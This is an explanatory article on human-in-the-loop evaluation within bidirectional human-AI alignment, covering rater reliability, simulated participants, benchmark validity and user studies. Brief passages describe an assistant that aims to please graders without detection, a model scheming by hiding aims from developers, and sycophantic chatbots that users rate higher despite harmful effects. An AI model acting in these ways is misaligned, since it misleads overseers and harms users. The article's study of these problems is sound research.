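# Human-in-the-loop evaluation in bidirectional human-AI alignment

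## What is bidirectional human-AI alignment, and what is human-in-the-loop evaluation?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want without harmful side effects. In 1960, before the field existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they want. Most research since then has treated alignment as a one-way process in which engineers shape the machine to fit people's goals.

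Bidirectional human-AI alignment is a research framework in which alignment includes changes in both AI systems and the people who use them. For example, someone who uses an AI system every day learns what it is good at, starts or stops trusting it, and hands some tasks over to it while taking others back.

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is any assessment of an AI system that includes human judgement, feedback or interaction. In the simplest case, a person reads a chatbot's answers and scores them. The alternative is fully automated evaluation. Whether software can do the whole assessment depends on what the evaluation is meant to show, and the bidirectional framework widens that range.

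### The two directions

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, defines bidirectional human-AI alignment as two connected processes. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI systems. Aligning humans to AI means studying how people adapt to AI in thought and behaviour, to help them understand, criticise and work with it, and adjust to its advances. "Humans" includes people who never use a system but are affected by it.

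When a woman tells her email assistant that its drafts sound stiff and it writes more loosely from then on, that is a small example of aligning AI to humans. An example of aligning humans to AI is a student who discovers that a chatbot invented two of the references in her essay and starts looking up every reference before she uses it. The improvement comes from her new habit, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

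Shen and colleagues include critical thinking about AI and the auditing of deployed systems in "aligning humans to AI", so they mean something closer to the opposite of the obedience the phrase may suggest. Still, there is some reason for concern, because *Co-Alignment* (2025) proposes a method for a person and an AI system to adapt to each other as they work together but leaves open how much influence the system should have over human thinking.

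Four research questions organise the literature in the review:

1. Which human values do alignment researchers study, and how do people specify them?
2. How can developers build those values into AI systems?
3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI?
4. How do people and societies change their behaviour in response to AI?

Questions 1 and 2 concern aligning AI to humans, and questions 3 and 4 the reverse. Evaluation comes up under both questions 2 and 4, but the methods are quite different.

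Shen and colleagues chose values as the goal of alignment over several alternatives, such as instructions and preferences. They used the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values, from psychology, to sort the values that researchers had studied, and added a class for what people want from AI as a tool, such as usability. Some values on the resulting list, such as protecting the environment, had no studies in the collection. If nobody has studied whether AI systems respect a value, there is no human or automatic test of it.

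### How Shen and colleagues made the review

The review started with 34,213 papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, natural language processing and machine learning, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The team then kept only papers that could help answer at least one of six questions about human values and AI, and applied a list of exclusions, which left 411 papers.

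Thirteen researchers coded the 411 papers. Shen coded every paper from its abstract and introduction, and twelve colleagues each took a share, so each paper had two coders. Once the team had settled on the framework, two people again coded each paper independently, in a separate round, to mark which parts of the framework it investigated. The review's findings about what is well studied and what is neglected come from this later round.

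Shen and colleagues concentrated on text-based language models, mainly in English. They left out voice assistants, physical robots and self-driving cars, so the review doesn't cover, for example, how passengers get used to driverless cars. They argue that their value categories and their approach to human-in-the-loop evaluation also apply to vision and robotics. That seems plausible to me, but they can't establish it from 411 papers about text.

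### The kinds of evaluation

Shen and colleagues divide methods for evaluating how well AI is aligned with humans into those that involve people and those that don't. The table shows how an invented shop could use each method to check whether its customer-service chatbot is polite.

| Group | Method | What the shop would do |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Human evaluation | Ask people to read transcripts and score them for politeness |
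| Human-in-the-loop | Human-AI collaborative evaluation | Have a language model score every transcript while people check the doubtful ones |
| Automatic | Human simulators | Let a program play an angry customer and have software record how the chatbot copes |
| Automatic | Benchmarks | Run a fixed set of test messages with a fixed scoring rule |
| Automatic | Distribution comparison | Measure how far the chatbot's mix of replies differs from the mix that human staff gave |

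The groups are less distinct than they look in the table. People are involved in the benchmark and the distribution comparison too, only earlier, because somebody wrote the benchmark's scoring rule and the distribution comparison needs a stock of replies from human staff. The table also has no separate row for an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems (many papers write "LLM-as-a-judge"). An AI judge counts as automatic evaluation when it works alone and as collaborative evaluation when people check part of its work.

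Using simulated humans is a problem when the claim is about people. *Co-Alignment* reports that letting both the human and AI sides adapt improved "synergy" by 46 percent and made the system more robust in unfamiliar conditions. But the experiments used surrogates in place of people, and the paper lists validation with human subjects as future work. The result may well hold for people, but surrogates adapt in the ways their designers chose, and the experiments don't show whether people adapt the same way.

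The review describes a different set of studies for aligning humans to AI. In studies of human-AI teams, researchers compare people working with an AI system against people working alone, on success and speed. They may also log what users do, survey them about mental effort and satisfaction, or look at whether users keep enough control to prevent a serious failure. Other studies look at society, through large opinion surveys or records of behaviour over long periods. These studies need many people and a lot of time.

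In studies of this sort, researchers measure the participants' own behaviour, beliefs or welfare rather than asking them to score a chatbot's transcripts. Shen and colleagues use the term "human-in-the-loop evaluation" only for methods of aligning AI to humans, but the broad definition includes interaction, so it also covers studies of human-AI teams, which cannot be run without people.

### What the review found about evaluation

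Shen and colleagues found that human-in-the-loop evaluation was much less explored than automatic evaluation across the 411 papers, based on how many papers dealt with each. This count shows where researchers put their effort but doesn't measure the quality of the human evaluations they ran.

The way the team selected papers probably didn't create the gap. They excluded papers with no human involvement, which should have tilted the collection towards work that involved people. A more likely cause is the difficulty of supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check, which the review discusses as "scalable oversight". On difficult tasks, it can be slow or infeasible for people to confirm that every step of a system's work fits their values, so researchers will often use a benchmark instead.

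The division between fields may matter too. Researchers in natural language processing and machine learning mostly collected people's ratings and rankings to use as training data, while researchers in human-computer interaction gathered richer signals, such as sketches, and analysed them to understand the people who made them. The skills for studying human behaviour and the tools for testing models at scale were largely in different research communities.

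On the human side, Shen and colleagues also found little research on teaching people the general skills they need to use and question AI, or on AI's wider influence on social relationships. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than its user, which the team warned might not stay true.

All of this describes the literature up to early 2024, about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. As of late 2026, the evidence for a shortage of human evaluation is nearly three years old, and a new count would be needed to tell whether the shortage persists.

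### From a review to a research programme

Shen and a changing group of collaborators have since held a series of meetings based on the framework. Their April 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, drew more than 100 submissions. Its agenda, set out in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), included human-in-the-loop frameworks and evaluation techniques for adjusting alignment in real time. Evaluation of this kind is more demanding than a test before release because it has to continue while the system is in use.

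In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) criticised alignment research for being mostly AI-centred, static and one-directional. If people and AI systems both keep changing, the result of even a good evaluation eventually goes out of date.

The review first went online in June 2024, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 as a position paper, a format for arguing a case. The 2024 version was mainly meant to clarify terms and organise a scattered literature. In the revised version, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) argue that researchers should state explicitly what they mean by "alignment" and reflect on it critically. The revision also changed "aligning humans to AI" to "aligning humans with AI" and added societal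 adaptation to the cognitive and behavioural kinds named in the abstract.

The position paper also emphasizes different gaps. Its abstract lists long-term interaction design, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding between people and AI, but not the shortage of human evaluation. I don't think this omission means much, since the 2024 abstract didn't mention the shortage either, and the later version is still based on a review of "over 400 papers". The paper's newer date is no reason to think its evidence about evaluation is newer.

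*Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) at the same conference, included a 35-minute part on evaluation and oversight, separate from Shen's part on human-in-the-loop AI and value alignment.

Evaluation became more prominent in the plans for a three-hour workshop at CHI 2026 in Barcelona. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) made it one of four themes and set "dynamic evaluation" as a goal, which meant assessing alignment for individuals, communities and whole societies, and finding ways to sustain it as people and models change. They also planned to ask participants how to measure bidirectional alignment, both technically and socially, so the people who built the framework still regarded its measurement as an open problem nearly two years after the review.

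### Raters, reliability and validity

A rater is a person who scores, labels or compares AI outputs for an evaluation. A panel is the group of raters whose judgements serve as the human standard in a study, such as three crowdworkers or eight cardiologists. When a paper reports that a system "matches human judgement", the match is with the judgement of a particular panel, so it helps to know who the raters were.

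Reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater at different times, give the same result. The coders in Shen and colleagues' review did much the same job as raters, but with papers instead of AI outputs. Shen and colleagues report a joint probability of agreement of 0.78, meaning that two coders gave the same answer in 78 percent of cases.

The agreement figure of 0.78 doesn't correct for chance, so it may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a category applies to one paper in ten, and two coders tick the box at random at that rate. They both tick it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both leave it blank with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Whether 0.78 is good therefore depends on how common the categories were. I'd treat the review's exact counts with some caution for this reason, though a gap described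 there as "much less explored" would probably remain even with a fair amount of coding error.

A rating is valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. Reliable ratings aren't always valid. For example, three raters might be asked to pick the more accurate of two chatbot answers about whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Answer A says yes, and answer B correctly says no. All three raters pick A without looking it up, because they grew up hearing that the Wall is visible from the Moon. They pick A again when they see the same pair a week later, so their ratings are consistent but don't measure accuracy.

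The raters are all wrong, but their reliability is perfect because they agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Adding thirty more raters with the same belief would only make the wrong result look more certain. An AI judge evaluated by its agreement with the panel would get a perfect score if it also picked A and look defective if it picked B.

The same ratings would be decent evidence for a different claim, that people like these raters find answer A more convincing. A company that wanted to know which answer its customers would believe could use the ratings without changing them.

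## Which alignment claims need human judgement?

Since the same ratings can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another, an evaluation has to start from a precise claim. Suppose the maker of a health assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines, announces that it is "aligned with its users". That could mean at least four things:

1. Users want the assistant to answer as it does, even when it declines to name a medicine and tells them to see a doctor. To find out, the maker has to ask them.
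2. People who use the assistant make better decisions about when to seek care. The maker has to compare what people do with it and without it.
3. The assistant's score of 94 out of 100 on an automated safety test means that its advice is safe. Clinicians have to grade some of the same answers without seeing the scores.
4. The assistant is right to send doubtful cases to a doctor, although this makes other patients wait longer. The maker may need the agreement of the people who bear the cost, including patients who have never opened the app.

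One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, users might love an assistant whose soothing tone leads them to put off an appointment they need.

### What users want

A claim about what people want needs evidence from people, but "want" has several meanings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with.

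A man on blood thinners asks the assistant for the strongest painkiller he can buy without a prescription. His instruction is to name one. His intention is to get through a day's work with a sore back. He has bought ibuprofen every month for a year, which is his revealed preference. His informed preference is different, because he would choose something else if he knew that taking ibuprofen with blood thinners raises the risk of serious bleeding. His interest lies in avoiding a bleed and finding out what is wrong with his back. Whether the assistant may withhold the drug's name if he insists is a question of values.

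| Goal of alignment | The assistant does what... | Evidence the maker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | The request and the reply, which software can often compare |
| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | The user's own account of what he meant |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows he prefers | Records of what he buys, clicks on and comes back to |
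| Informed preferences | he would want if he were rational and informed | His choice after a clinician has explained the risks |
| Interests | is objectively best for him | His health and how his life goes, plus a view of what counts as doing well |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | The principles that affected people endorse, and arguments about whether those principles are fair |

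Revealed preferences are the easiest of these to study because the records already exist. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing alignment work as relying heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. Gabriel gives several reasons to distrust revealed preferences. Ignorance or addiction can lead people to choose things that harm them. People also adapt to deprivation, so a patient whose doctors have dismissed her for years may be delighted with a careless two-line answer. And behaviour reveals preferences only in situations people actually face, so it provides little evidence about emergencies, where a health assistant's mistakes matter most.

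Asking for informed preferences avoids some of this, but somebody has to decide which facts the man should hear and what counts as reasoning well about them, so the result is no longer a plain observation of what he wants. A clinician who explains the bleeding risk and then asks him again gets an approximation of his informed preference, and a different clinician might get a different one.

Gabriel favours values because principles can combine respect for a person's wishes with limits on harm to that person and to others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to measure. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are only means to something else. An interviewer could then ask the man what he paid attention to when he made a health decision he was proud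 of. This question is more usable than "What are your values?", though the answer still depends on his memory and candour.

### What the assistant does to its users

A claim that the assistant improves people's decisions is also about people, but their opinions can't show whether it is true. A user may be grateful for reassurance that kept her away from a doctor for too long. To test the claim, the assistant's maker has to observe what users do, usually in an experiment with a comparison group.

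Systems that run on the same language model can behave differently, so testing the model alone, which needs no users, can't show which system is safer. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two clinical systems that share a model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

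They write behaviour in use as *B = f(M, S, C)*. *M* is the model, *S* is everything around it, such as prompts, memory and interface, and *C* is the context, which includes the users, the task and oversight arrangements. To learn about *B* from *M* alone, an evaluator has to hold *S* and *C* fixed or assume that they don't matter. Neither approach works well for a health assistant, because a nurse and a frightened parent will do different things with the same reply.

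Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two trained coders examine what 16 benchmarks score. None scored whether a system helps its user check an answer, for instance by stating its assumptions or how uncertain it is. Separately, the team used 180 transcripts to test a prompt that told models to support checking. Claude Opus 4.7's average score for this rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. So developers can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

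However, these scores are based on transcripts. The parent can skip the assumptions listed in a reply, so even the top score doesn't show whether users check anything.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that companies collect a lot of data on real use, but point out that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals. Someone who asks about the same chest pain every day for two weeks improves the retention figures, even if the answers aren't helping.

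### What an automated score measures

A safety score is informative only if the benchmark awards points for safe answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined what they were testing, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were open to dispute. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness".

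Some of the papers drew their evidence from realistic tasks or comparisons with other tests instead of from raters. Somebody still had to judge that the task was realistic or that the other test was sound.

The human check can be small relative to the work it supports. Bean and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen 2,189 articles for their review. They compared its decisions with human labels on 50 articles, and it scored 84 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and missed articles. The model narrowed the set to 522 articles, which experts then reviewed by hand. This review could correct wrong inclusions but could not recover articles the model had wrongly excluded.

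For the health assistant, the maker could draw a random sample of answers from across the range of scores and have clinicians grade them blind, because most lay raters can't tell whether a dose is right. A study from another field suggests that the clinicians should also record their reasons. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared an AI judge of model behaviour with 50 people on 50 scenarios. Their scores correlated strongly (r = 0.84), and they agreed on whether the result was a pass, borderline or fail in 70 percent of the scenarios. But the AI judge marked only 63 percent of the good behaviours that most people had marked as present. The paper interprets this to mean that people and the AI judge often reached similar verdicts for different reasons.

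When an AI judge and a human reach the same verdict for different reasons, they may disagree on future cases. Suppose the AI judge passes an answer because it ends with "consult your doctor", and a clinician passes it because the dose is correct. If the assistant later gives a dangerous dose with the same ending, the judge will still pass it, but the clinician will reject it.

### Whether a trade-off is legitimate

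If the assistant sends everyone with a doubtful symptom to a doctor, some cancers are found earlier but other patients wait longer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats decisions that affect several people as a problem of social choice, which means combining conflicting preferences into one rule. If each person's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard optimisation software can find the rule with the greatest total benefit that keeps the harm to any group below a limit, but the limit has to be set separately. The paper illustrates this with people's real preferences on questions such as who should receive a donated kidney.

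A rule could be sensible and still lack legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. It gives the example of social media platforms, which became better at serving users while the public increasingly questioned why a handful of firms should control what people see. An evaluator using this definition has to find out what the people affected believe.

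Whether those people must also have a say in the rule is more controversial. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting experts choose an AI system's norms with letting everyone affected choose them. Proof that certain norms were correct would justify imposing them. But reasonable people disagree about the norms, and even about whether a correct answer exists, so democratic approaches try to supply a political justification instead.

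Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for a democratic approach is that it prevents unjustified coercion. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner. If he can easily buy the meat himself or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced him. But the refusal could be coercive if that assistant has become the standard way to shop. By the same reasoning, consent matters much more when a hospital makes the health assistant the only way to book an appointment than when it is one app among ten.

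Competition between assistants protects users better than bystanders. A patient whose wait has grown because of other people's referrals can't shorten it by choosing a different app.

Democratic approaches also have problems. The rules of a vote or discussion need justification too, and some of the people affected may reject them. Or people may agree only on something so minimal that it decides few real cases. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, at least for some uses, with safeguards against monopoly. For the health assistant, clinicians could work out how many missed cancers and extra days of waiting would result from each referral threshold, and a group of patients could choose among the thresholds.

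Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that three common methods (crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback and training on written principles) fail to give morally controversial outputs enough political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this criticism misunderstands the methods, which put norms into a system but leave open who chooses them. Both positions imply that the maker can't present its hired raters' scores as the patients' consent.

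Even real consent would support only part of the claim that the assistant is aligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a system can be misaligned in other ways even when people agree on a fair procedure. For example, patients could choose a threshold fairly and the assistant could still misapply it.

### Claims a machine can settle

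Some alignment claims can be checked without human raters once the standard is fixed. For example, a program can search the replies and count violations to test the claim that "in 10,000 test conversations, the assistant never recommended more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day to an adult." The result still depends on human judgement, because pharmacologists set the limit and somebody chose the conversations.

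In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took about eleven days and depends on 29,511 smaller theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

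Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that the proof assistant Lean can verify that a proof establishes the stated proposition, but not that the proposition is the one somebody meant to prove. The risk of a mismatch is small for Fermat's theorem, because any mathematician can read the formal statement and compare it with the famous one, but nobody has a comparable formal statement of "gives safe medical advice".

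*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't determine how to apply them in a particular case, so many decisions remain open after a developer has written a list of principles. For example, if someone with a bad headache asks what to take, "be helpful" favours naming a tablet, while "avoid harm" may favour sending her to a doctor. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses a similar medical choice to show how much depends on the discretion of whoever judges the outputs. If software reports that an assistant complies with its principles in 98 percent of cases, that figure depends partly on somebody's interpretation of compliance.

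### Could a good enough model replace people?

A critic might agree with all of this and still see no need to keep asking people. If a model could predict what users would say, do and accept, developers could use its predictions instead.

The maker would first have to show that the model was good enough, and that takes data from people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine when researchers may treat simulated participants as interchangeable with real ones. Researchers often show that a model matches people on some questions, then use it alone on related ones. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions that together would make this safe.

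Checking a model on a set of questions assumes, among other things, that its training data contain none of the questions in the relevant range. Otherwise the model may do well on the questions used for checking because it has memorised them, and then do worse on new ones. This assumption is hard to confirm for the largest commercial models, because their developers typically don't release the training data.

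The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity under study, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy on average. Suppose that 60 percent of older users and 60 percent of younger users want the assistant to refer them to a doctor, but a model predicts 65 percent for older users and 55 percent for younger ones. If the groups are equally large, the model's overall figure of 60 percent is correct, but its predictions show a ten-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist. In general, when a researcher regresses the predicted outcome on a single characteristic *Z*, prediction errors *ε* shift the estimated effect by Cov(*Z*, *ε*)/Var(*Z*). In this example, the shift is 2.5/0.25, or ten points.

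Highly accurate labels can still bias an estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To rule out such errors, a researcher would need to know how people answer, which would leave little reason to simulate their answers.

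A validation covers a particular model, population and range of questions, so the maker has to repeat it with people whenever any of these changes, rather than at a fixed interval. Such changes would include an update to the model that plays the patients, a launch in a country with a different health system, or a wave of questions about a new drug.

A maker may need relatively few human answers if it can define every scenario in advance. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton, who define a complete set of scenarios and collect human answers for a random sample. They use part of the sample to find the best prompts and the rest to estimate the model's accuracy across the whole set. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. A maker could list 5,000 combinations of symptom, age and medicine, ask people about 300 of them, and have a defensible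 estimate for the other 4,700, but not for any combination missing from the list. The alternative is to collect a smaller human sample in every study and use it to correct the simulated answers.

Simulating participants is less risky when real people will answer the questions later. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to find survey questions that different groups might interpret differently, before the survey goes to real participants. If the simulation misses a confusing question, the human answers may still reveal the problem.

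The critic's proposal has another weakness when applied to the trade-off over waiting times. A model might correctly predict that a patient would agree to wait longer, but the prediction isn't her agreement, just as an accurate election forecast isn't a vote. A good model could in principle forecast a rule's legitimacy if that means only that people accept the rule, but no model can provide their consent if legitimacy requires it.

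### What human approval can't show

Raters see what an AI system does, but it is difficult to work out its goals from this because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Gabriel discusses a version of this problem for AI systems that learn from people, since any behaviour a person shows is consistent with many different goals.

Two health assistants could give identical answers to 1,000 test questions even though one aims to improve the patient's health and the other to please graders. Every rater would give them the same marks. The assistants would differ only where the true answer is unwelcome and a grader is unlikely to notice a false one. Shen and colleagues mention the general problem that AI systems may make "correct" decisions for "incorrect" reasons that are hard to detect.

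The objection is correct about approval. But other evidence about a system's aims, such as its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions or signs of its internal reasoning, also needs someone to interpret it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it hides aims its developers wouldn't accept. An experiment on a different model, used as a test case for scheming, may or may not be relevant, and a person has to judge how much weight to give it. Experts may disagree. They may also become far too confident by treating several results as independent when the same error affects all of them.

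How much human judgement can establish about a claim depends on what makes the claim true. What users want depends on their attitudes, so a careful survey of the right people comes close to settling it. Whether the assistant improves users' decisions depends on what they do, so evaluators need to observe them, though users' own opinions about the improvement may be wrong. Clinicians' grades are only evidence that advice is safe, and records of what later happened to patients could show that the grades were wrong.

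Legitimacy is harder to judge. The acceptance of those affected may be necessary, but Gabriel's distinction between facts and values gives a reason to doubt that it is enough, since people can be mistaken about what ought to happen. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats human preferences as evidence about alignment, not as its final standard. For example, approval from most patients would not make it fair for an assistant to give worse advice to people who write in broken English.

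## How are an AI system's effects on people measured?

Suppose 70 percent of the people who use the health assistant then choose the right kind of care. That figure doesn't show whether the assistant helped, because 75 percent of them might have chosen correctly without it. Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision with and without the assistant, so researchers have to estimate what its users would have chosen without it.

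| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Groups that chance has assigned to use the system, another version of it, or nothing | Whether the system caused an average difference | Usually short, often with an artificial task |
| Before-and-after measures | The same people before and after using the system | How much people changed | Practice or outside events may explain the change |
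| Long-term study | The same people at many points over weeks or months | Whether an effect grows, fades or reverses | Costly, and some people drop out |
| Questionnaire | Users' answers about one or more systems | What users think and feel | Users may be wrong about what a system does to them |

Random assignment makes groups similar on average in age, illness, education and everything else, including things nobody recorded. The difference in average outcomes, *E*[*Y* | assistant] − *E*[*Y* | no assistant], estimates the assistant's average effect. In the example this is 70 − 75, or −5 percentage points. But with 300 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points, so the study couldn't distinguish a harmful assistant from one with no effect. With 2,000 in each group, the margin falls below 3 points.

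The comparison also has to match the claim. A trial that compares a friendly chatbot with a formal one measures the effect of friendliness, but it can't determine whether either version is better or worse than no chatbot.

Researchers often combine designs. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants made decisions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone, and reported their confidence in themselves. The last stage tested whether the AI's confidence had a lasting influence on theirs. This sequence can't by itself separate the AI's influence from the effects of practice. Doing that would require a group that works alone throughout.

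### Medical decisions with a language model

A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, separate from their review of benchmarks, in which 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios. Participants who used three language models were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate course of action and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Yet the models performed strongly when researchers tested them alone.

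Bean and colleagues traced the gap to incomplete exchanges of information and to participants' difficulty in using the models' suggestions. Such losses compound. For example, if 80 percent of users mention the symptom that matters, the model names the right condition for 95 percent of those users, and 70 percent of the users who see the right condition pick it out from the alternatives, then only 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 53 percent, reach the right answer this way. Tested alone, the model would score close to 95 percent.

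The participants made decisions about imaginary illnesses. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to read a long reply, so the gap could be larger or smaller in practice.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The same paper describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model again did well alone. A trial with 50 people can easily miss a moderate benefit, so this is weaker evidence than the larger study's result.

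### Does it help if the AI's confidence fits the user's?

Even a user with all the right information must decide when to trust the AI over her own judgement. Many systems show a confidence figure to help her decide. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested whether these figures are more useful when they fit the user's own confidence. They recruited 703 people to play an online card game.

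In each of 24 rounds, the game draws one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant sees 21 cards from the pile, states how confident she is that the drawn card is red, and guesses its colour. She then sees the AI's estimate and may change her answer. A correct final guess earns a point worth £0.12, and a wrong one loses a point.

The AI's estimates were calibrated, so when it gave a 69 percent chance of red, the card was red 69 percent of the time. But the AI gave the same estimate for two kinds of pile, one with a higher share of red cards than the estimate and one with a lower share. The participant's 21 cards could help her tell them apart.

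Human and AI confidence are aligned, in this paper's sense, if the chance of red never falls when both are at least as high as before. For human confidence *h* ≤ *h′* and AI confidence *a* ≤ *a′*, this requires

*P*(red | *a*, *h*) ≤ *P*(red | *a′*, *h′*).

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. Suppose the AI gives 69 percent whether the participant's confidence is low or high, but the card is red 60 percent of the time when the participant's confidence is low and 50 percent when it is high. The error is 0.10, and a participant who sensibly trusts higher confidence more will make mistakes.

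Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample of the pile and had an error of 0.06. Another saw cards that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate and had an error of 0.10. A low-alignment group saw cards that hid this difference, such as too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI estimated, and had an error of 0.20.

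When participants began with the worse colour, the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than the low-alignment group did. But the groups had seen different cards, and a poor first guess after a fair sample may not be comparable to one after a misleading sample. Analysing only the rounds that began badly therefore loses some of the protection against confounding that random assignment provides.

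Another group provides a cleaner comparison because it saw the same mix of cards as the low-alignment group but received adjusted AI estimates. The researchers derived the adjustment from the games of 302 other participants. The adjustment cut the error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the rate of good final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for a gain was strong in rounds that began with a good guess but weak in rounds that began with a bad one. A fuller adjustment might help more, but the difference in cards probably accounts for part of the 15-point gap.

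Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, reused the card-game data to ask how quickly someone could learn when to follow the AI. They sorted human confidence into four levels and the AI's into 13. Without alignment, a learner has to find the best choice for each of the 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, she has to find only four cut-offs in the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own.

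The paper measures regret, which is the total loss during learning compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. In the worst case, any method's regret grows at least as fast as √(*H* · *B* · *T*), where *H* and *B* are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels and *T* is the number of decisions. Under perfect alignment, the regret of the paper's algorithm grows no faster than √(*H* · *T* · log *T*), so finer AI confidence levels no longer make learning harder.

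Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on the recorded games and on 15,063 predictions by 471 people from an older study. Algorithms that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that didn't, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting people's incomes, where higher AI confidence didn't reliably go with a higher chance of a positive outcome. The results show that the learning problem becomes easier for an algorithm, but not whether people also learn faster, because no new participants took part.

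### When people like what doesn't help them

In the card game, software can work out which guess was better. Most effects on people have no correct answer to check against, so evaluators may be tempted to measure people's satisfaction instead.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effects of flattering chatbots in two randomised experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Some talked to a chatbot that tended to endorse their actions, and the rest to one that didn't. After eight rounds of conversation, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the second did on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

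Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that collected only these ratings would have chosen the chatbot that made people less inclined to apologise. The study measured that harm through stated intentions, though, and did not follow up to see who apologised.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both opinions and an action after a month of use. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal or political topics. Participants were to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every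 weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished the study.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points, so a one-day study would have overestimated the lasting appeal almost threefold. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking chatbots, and it rose over the month even as their advantage in engagement shrank.

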